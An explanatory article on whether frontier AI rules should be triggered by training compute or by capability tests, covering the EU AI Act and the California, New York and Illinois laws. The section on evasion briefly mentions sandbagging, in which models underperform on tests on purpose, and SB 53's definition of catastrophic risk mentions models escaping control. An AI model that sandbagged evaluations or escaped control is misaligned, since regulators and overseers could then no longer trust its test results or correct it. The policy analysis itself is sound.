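# Regulating AI by how it was built or by what it can demonstrably do

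## What decides whether a rule applies to an AI model

In 2023 governments began to write rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most AI models are too weak or too narrow to do damage on a large scale, so the rules need a way to pick out the few that might. Lawmakers have two main ways to do this. They can go by how a developer built the model, which in practice usually means how much computation the training took, or by what the model can demonstrably do, for instance whether it can find the flaws that let an attacker into a computer network. The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws start from computation, while leading developers' own safety policies start from tests.

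A rule's trigger is the fact that decides whether the rule applies to a model or its developer. The duty is what the developer must then do, such as notify a regulator, run safety tests, or protect the model against theft. People who argue about AI rules often confuse the two. Someone who says "the threshold is too low" may object to which models the rule covers, or may really object to the paperwork, which could be reduced without changing the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the choice into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to use to identify those models, what value of the metric to set, and which requirements to impose. The first four questions shape the trigger, and the fifth sets the duty.

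Thresholds are an old regulatory tool. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value, and gives examples from other fields. US law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and it limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The bank rule assumes that larger banks are more dangerous, while the lead rule relies on a laboratory test for lead.

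The trigger that makes a rule apply to an AI model can be process-based or behaviour-based. A process-based trigger depends on how developers made the model: the computation, the training data, or the model's descent from another model. The standard example is the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest tier once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A behaviour-based trigger depends on what a model does when someone tests or uses it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model's score on a benchmark (a standardised test) of finding software vulnerabilities. Some laws also count revenue or spending, which describe the company more than its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these financial thresholds and compute thresholds are more common in regulation than definitions based on performance.

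### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled.

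For a language model the total is easy to approximate. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that software has chopped into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, and about four more on the way back, when the training software works out how to change each parameter. Hence the usual formula, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give for large models of the standard design, where every parameter works on every token:

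training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the EU threshold.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At half that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about nine and a half weeks to train the invented model.

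Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore mean anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that spans the threshold. The total also depends on what is counted. The EU counts both fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. They also thought the details hardly mattered while compute was growing fourfold every year. That seems right for a model well clear of the threshold, but an extra 14 per cent would be enough to change the invented model's legal status.

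### What a capability evaluation involves

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given task, here usually a dangerous one. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help criminals shut down a hospital, so the tester first chooses a task that stands in for the danger, such as finding and exploiting a hidden security flaw in each of 40 programs.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the best the model can do. The tester tries different instructions, gives the model tools and time, and perhaps fine-tunes it for the job. The effect of elicitation on the result is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of cracking each program on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will crack about 10 per cent of the programs if it is allowed one attempt at each, and the same model will crack about 65 per cent if it is allowed ten.

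The tester then scores the results. A benchmark produces a number, while red-teaming, in which experts probe a model more freely for a particular weakness, may produce a written judgement. Finally, someone compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set beforehand at which extra duties or safeguards begin. If the threshold in the example were half the programs, the number of attempts allowed would alone determine whether the model reached it.

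The comparison can also involve a good deal of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, under which existing safeguards stay in place if a model is "sufficiently below the relevant Capability Thresholds". The chief executive and a designated officer decide what counts as sufficient.

### What each kind of trigger has going for it

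The case for compute, which Heim and Koessler make well, rests mostly on convenience. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and know the approximate figure before they start. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. At 2024 prices and an optimistic rental rate, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods ends up with a worse model.

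A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to risk. Scaling laws, which are observed patterns, show that more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text). Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and combining them makes the link between compute and risk looser still. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. (These figures are invented; nobody has measured the real ones.) Abilities can also improve suddenly as compute increases. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do almost no arithmetic, and that performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler themselves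 call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Measuring loss instead would be of limited help. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

If lawmakers worry about cyberattacks, a test of a model's hacking skill addresses that worry directly, whether the skill came from a huge training run, better data or a clever shortcut. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching thresholds to their purpose in this way by default. In practice, though, a developer can run the test only once the model exists, thorough testing takes experts and time, and two competent testers can reach different results. Measurement is also not getting easier, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,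 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Heim and Koessler grade both metrics in what they describe as a first-pass ranking:

| | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No |
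| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium |

Two advocates of compute thresholds assigned these grades in 2024, using their own judgement. Even so, the lead they gave tests on correlation with risk is strikingly small. Tests, like compute, are a proxy for risk, though a closer one, because a high score does not make a model dangerous if defenders have better tools than attackers or if nobody with bad intentions can access it.

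### False positives, false negatives and first filters

Any trigger will sometimes apply the rule to a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative).

The typical false positive of a compute threshold is a large model with weak capabilities. The false negatives are small models with one dangerous ability, or efficient models that do more with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a modest drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. More recently, the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced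 the frontier.

Testing what a model can do produces different errors from looking at how it was built. A test may give a false positive if the benchmark answers were in the model's training data. False negatives are the greater worry, because failure to find an ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If a model fails all fifty of fifty independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation accounts only for chance, and not for the possibility that a better tester would have got better results from the model.

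How much an error matters depends on what the trigger leads to. Some triggers settle a model's status outright, as the lead limit does for a toy. Others only lead to further scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds used this way, as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards were required. Because compute is a crude metric, it would trigger only light, reversible duties, with heavier ones imposed on better evidence. They would allow some precautions at the filter stage, such as strong security, as long as the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless. Environmental regulators in the United States already work this way, doing a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

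The argument is good, but it depends on the filter missing few dangerous models. Suppose a compute line catches 20 of 200 new models, including four of the five dangerous ones. Testers can clear the 16 harmless models with modest effort, but they never see the fifth dangerous one. Because later tests can correct a filter's false positives but not its false negatives, the line should err on the low side. The Claude figures therefore count more against using 10²⁶ FLOP as the sole test of coverage than against filtering by compute. But if the line drops too far, it will catch too many models. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared. *Beyond Training* (2026) still regards compute as a useful pre-screen, but argues that a pre-screen does not govern what happens after training.

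### Evasion, ageing, timing and measurement

The same four questions apply to any trigger in any jurisdiction: how developers can evade it, how well it works as time passes, when it is known whether a model meets it, and who does the measuring.

Heim and Koessler point out that less compute means a worse model, but this holds only while the methods stay the same. A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by building on an existing model or by letting a smaller model spend more computation on each answer. To evade a rule based on test results, a developer can choose easy tests, or train a model to do badly on the known ones while it keeps the underlying skill. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

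Rules based on fixed numbers go out of date fastest. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 16 in three years, so what once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6 × 10²³. The threshold should not necessarily fall as fast. Heim and Koessler point out that there would be reason to raise it if society got better at defending itself or if models above it turned out to be harmless. Another option is a definition that moves with the field, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition doesn't go out of date, but a model can drop out of it without becoming any safer.

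A duty cannot take effect before anyone can tell whether it applies. For example, a developer's duty to guard a model against theft during training cannot depend on a test of the finished model. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that developers can prepare if they know early that a rule will apply.

The case for compute looks weakest at present on the question of who measures it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many companies may conclude a rule does not cover them if they are left to decide for themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Heim and Koessler's "high" rating for outside verification therefore describes what cloud providers could do more than what anyone does now. Developers mostly keep their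 compute figures secret, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. The ranking understates the advantage of tests here, since anyone with enough access to a model can rerun a test, whereas the finished model carries no reliable record of how much computation went into it.

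## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and the capability test behind it

The AI Act's strictest tier is for general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 makes this the legal test and says capabilities should be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but it doesn't name a benchmark or a score. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, though its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, can try to rebut the presumption. The legal test is therefore based on behaviour, although models usually enter the tier through the compute presumption, which is based on how they were built.

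Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers in the strictest tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The legal test compares models with one another, so its content changes as the field advances. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 reject the idea of a fixed level of capability. The 10²⁵ threshold, however, stays the same until someone amends it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists only four models above it at the end of 2023. Passing it was then good evidence that a model was near the frontier, but it is weaker evidence now that some models have been trained with more than ten times as much compute.

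### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before a large training run starts, so a provider may give notice before the model exists. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because later training counts towards the same total.

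The provider may use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model is well behind the frontier. The Commission wants benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and it strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design and data. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one at 10²⁶. A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, although these can help it meet the duties that come with the classification.

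The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument and end only if it agrees. Even then, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Heim and Koessler's first filter would have triggered only light duties until the model was tested, whereas the Act imposes the full set as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold.

### Designating a model below the line

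For a model below the line, the Commission has to make the first move. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. *Annex XIII* to the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
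- benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities
- its impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights for combining these criteria. Only market impact has a numerical threshold, 10,000 business users, and reaching it does not by itself put a model in the tier.

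Suppose a developer matched the frontier with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would meet the definition in Article 51, but its provider would have no duty to notify anyone. On the Commission's reading, that duty arises at present only when a model passes the compute line or when a provider heavily modifies a model already in the tier, generally with a third of its original compute. The rule would therefore reach this model only if the Commission or the panel noticed it. The provider's duties would start when it learned of the Commission's decision, and it could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

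The Act also allows the Commission to designate a model whose provider crossed the compute threshold and failed to report it. The provider's duties then apply from the date of crossing, and it may face a fine. A designation therefore does not prove that anyone found dangerous or frontier-level capabilities. The Commission has been able to designate models on either ground since 2 August 2025.

### Which operations count

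The provider counts the compute and may choose its own method, within the 30 per cent margin, but must document its assumptions and report the result to two significant figures. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, at any stage from the main training run onwards. If a developer merges two existing models, the compute used to build both counts. If it generates artificial training data and keeps only the best tenth, the compute used to generate the rest counts too.

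Several kinds of compute are exempt:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research whose only product is what the staff learned
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training
- the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one
- the generation of artificial data that is publicly accessible

The last exemption can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Take the invented model from the previous section, with 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that one trillion of those tokens were the best tenth of ten trillion generated by a private 200-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating all ten trillion took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This raises the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.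 If the developer published all ten trillion tokens, the total would fall back to 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission has a practical reason for the exemption, since public artificial text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. But the exemption also lets a company near the threshold lower its total without changing the model.

The arithmetic for training compute is fairly reliable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, compare two calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. They worry more about definitions, because each rule on what to count gives developers an incentive to comply technically while avoiding its purpose.

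They also doubt that a regulator could check the figures thoroughly without new legal powers or international agreements. They suggest that providers report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, and that regulators protect whistleblowers and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This last check uses capability to test the compute figure, which is the reverse of what Article 51 does.

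### Measuring capability, generality and reach

Erben and colleagues wrote one of six studies by outside experts that the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published on 14 October 2025. The studies informed the guidelines but do not represent the Commission's position. Three of the other five propose ways to measure what compute only approximates.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a way to apply the legal test for high-impact capabilities. They ran 33 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard specialist questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination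 accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models. To calculate a model's score, a tester expresses each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

A regulator would pick a model that it considered borderline and use that model's score as the cut-off. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached that level, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its efficient training. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although it was trained with nearly four times the compute needed for the presumption. With this cut-off, Meta would have had a good argument for taking Llama 3.1 405B out of the tier.

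The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark. But the method is more fragile near a legal cut-off, where small differences decide which side a model falls on. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, missed the cut-off by 0.05, which an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have made up. Poor elicitation can distort the results far more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of its token allowance before it could answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this failure and call the exercise a proof of concept.

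They also expect the test to become outdated quickly. Their data are from February 2025, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic borderline case than GPT-4o. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. A provider might also deliberately score low on the test. They think the damage to its reputation would discourage this, and they propose that the regulator's results prevail if the regulator gets substantially better results with the same method. The reputational deterrent seems weak for a company that can publish impressive results on other benchmarks.

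*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier step of deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission currently uses compute for this too, with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Models below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose, and models above it can fall outside the category. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

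Burden and colleagues would instead test four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They grade each test question by how much of an ability it demands. A model's score for that ability is the level of demand at which the model answers correctly half the time. They then average the scores to get a single measure of generality.

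They tried this on 15 models without recommending a final cut-off. By their averages, eight models would count as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. They suggest that 4.0 matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but their average for GPT-4o is 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73, so at 4.0 it would not count as general-purpose at all, while a model with 14 billion parameters would. It is hard to believe that lawmakers intended that result. The method may still be useful for comparing models, but the cut-off would need much more work before regulators could use it to assign legal duties.

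Reach, meaning how many people use a model, is a different criterion. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) that a mediocre model can still affect a whole society if millions of people use it. For example, a slight political bias may hardly influence one user but shift public debate when repeated across a population. They propose that every large provider report monthly how many people use each model, both through the provider's own website or app and through the interfaces that other software connects to, and that the regulator add up the figures. They reject download counts and other public proxies because these do not show how many people in the EU are using a model now, and they reject surveys because most users do not know which version they are using.

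The argument for this criterion is not backed by measurements of the harm. Röttger and colleagues do not set a cut-off, and suggest only that reach might matter once it affects millions of users. It is also unclear whether the Act would allow a weak but popular model to be designated for its reach alone. The Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start) treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative.

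### Whether to move the line

Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has limited staff to examine them, and they believe that 10²⁵ also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They concede that 10²⁵ may be reasonable if the aim is to cover more than the frontier, so their recommendation depends heavily on what they think the tier is for. The threshold would also need to be raised repeatedly, because if the compute used to train leading models grows four- to five-fold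 a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

Falling compute needs are a reason for a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues would rather have the Commission designate individual models than lower the threshold, which could bring in many old ones. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to defend now that some Claude models, as IT之家 reported, have advanced the frontier with less compute. Under that threshold, the Commission would have had to find and designate those models one by one.

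A relative threshold would avoid setting a fixed compute figure. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is within the target of 10 to 20. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could not plan around a moving threshold and that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Like a fixed threshold, it would also miss efficient models.

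The compute threshold in Article 51 has so far stayed at 10²⁵. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026. It marks any text added or changed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, but it marks none in this article.

### How many models are above it

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models starting from the total supply of AI computing. They combined two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the slower one three times the weight, to get a rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that training released models would use 40 per cent of the supply in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.

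To divide the budget among models of different sizes, they used a pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. They then filled each size band with models until its share ran out. A thousand runs with varying assumptions gave these totals:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% range) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% range) |
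|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 23 models for the end of 2024 was close to the 24 that the research group Epoch AI had found. Their ranges also contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker support because they had fitted their method to data from those years. Their totals are probably too low for the world, because the underlying database includes only notable models, and may be too high for the EU, where some of the models are not on sale. Uncertainty about the inputs can produce much wider ranges. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007 models.

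Kumar and Manning cite a count of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and Epoch AI has since listed 33. A total of 33 would be at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025 and well below the range for the end of 2026. This does not refute the forecast, because the list is a snapshot of the models Epoch could identify from public information, and the true number may be much higher.

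The counts are also less reliable than they look. Where developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark performance, so an efficient model can appear to have used more compute than it did. This matters more for the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projected around 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's median of 24. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's, both projections may be too high.

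### What changed in August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year they applied. Its guidelines set 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. From then on it can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

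The Commission can use its power to demand information to question compute figures that it previously had to take largely on trust. Its power to evaluate models could matter even more to the capability test. A provider that wants to leave the tier has an incentive to submit a low score, and DeepSeek-R1's result shows that a poor testing set-up can produce one by accident. The Commission can now run the model itself to see whether it scores higher. How well this works will depend on its testers, and in 2025 the Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first.

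## The 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois

The 10²⁶ figure in American state law comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological data. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, it also required reports from cloud companies that hosted clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need less than twelve days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that much compute in 2023, so the figure was a guess about what the next generation of models would use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers in California had already borrowed the figure.

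### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, set a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. (A separate clause dealt with fine-tuned models.) Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for the chips in a 10²⁶ run. At that rate, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost threshold would have determined which models were covered. If the price of computing had then halved, the effective compute threshold would have doubled without any amendment. The policy writer Dean Ball pointed out this automatic adjustment in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), published in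 his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

The bill required a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely, and placed duties on cloud operators and auditors as well as developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, finds that the bill went much further than the EU AI Act.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to the trigger. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks", regardless of training cost.

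Newsom's worry about false negatives is sound, but the veto did nothing about small models either. A state that wanted to regulate models by their actual risks would have to test every one, including the great majority that nobody suspects are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published soon after the veto, objects that this would mean thousands of pointless evaluations, at a cost that many start-ups could not survive. A state could also keep a compute threshold and add a separate rule for small models, so Newsom's argument better supports adding a second trigger than dropping the first.

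After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They considered training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but thought it best combined with other metrics for most purposes. According to a summary on the Open Legal Blog Archive, they cautioned that thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players". Such a threshold could miss a small company with a powerful model, for example.

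### What the three laws count

Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, in September 2025. It kept the trigger he had criticised a year earlier but dropped the price condition. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and is usable for a wide range of tasks.

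New York took longer to adopt the same definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally also required a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it, and signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also uses that wording, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

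The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.05 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. Integer operations also count, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

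The statutes give much less detail on counting compute than the European Commission's guidelines do. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the Commission's rules. California's definition doesn't mention generated data. Lawmakers wrote that the total "shall include" the listed items, so the state could argue that other compute also counts, but the developer could reasonably argue for stopping at 9 × 10²⁵. SB 53 and RAISE also don't include a calculation method or a margin of error.

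A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the 10^26 line, so in principle the laws can apply before the model exists.

### The revenue floor

SB 53 has two tiers. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall only on the large ones:

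| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| On releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
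| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks | Also run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

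As the last row of the table shows, SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue floor, which misreads the text but is close to accurate in practice.

The floor creates its own gap. A start-up with almost no revenue could pay for a 10²⁶ run with investors' money and not have to write a safety framework. Even a company whose sales passed $500 million in March would stay in the lower tier until the following January. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this problem, and the legislature made it larger by raising the floor from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. But in the findings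 at the start of SB 53, they conceded that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed", which is close to the argument in Newsom's veto.

A large developer that crosses the compute line must also assess what its models can do. Its framework must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how it assesses models against them, but the company chooses those thresholds itself, and they apply only to its frontier models. SB 53 encourages but does not require the company to report a serious incident caused by one of its models below 10²⁶. But the whistleblower provisions protect covered staff of a frontier developer who raise catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, including the smaller ones.

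New York and Illinois keep the same revenue floor but impose different duties. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers there must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running the programme. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each of the three states' laws can apply to developers based elsewhere if people in that state can use their models.

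### How the definitions can change

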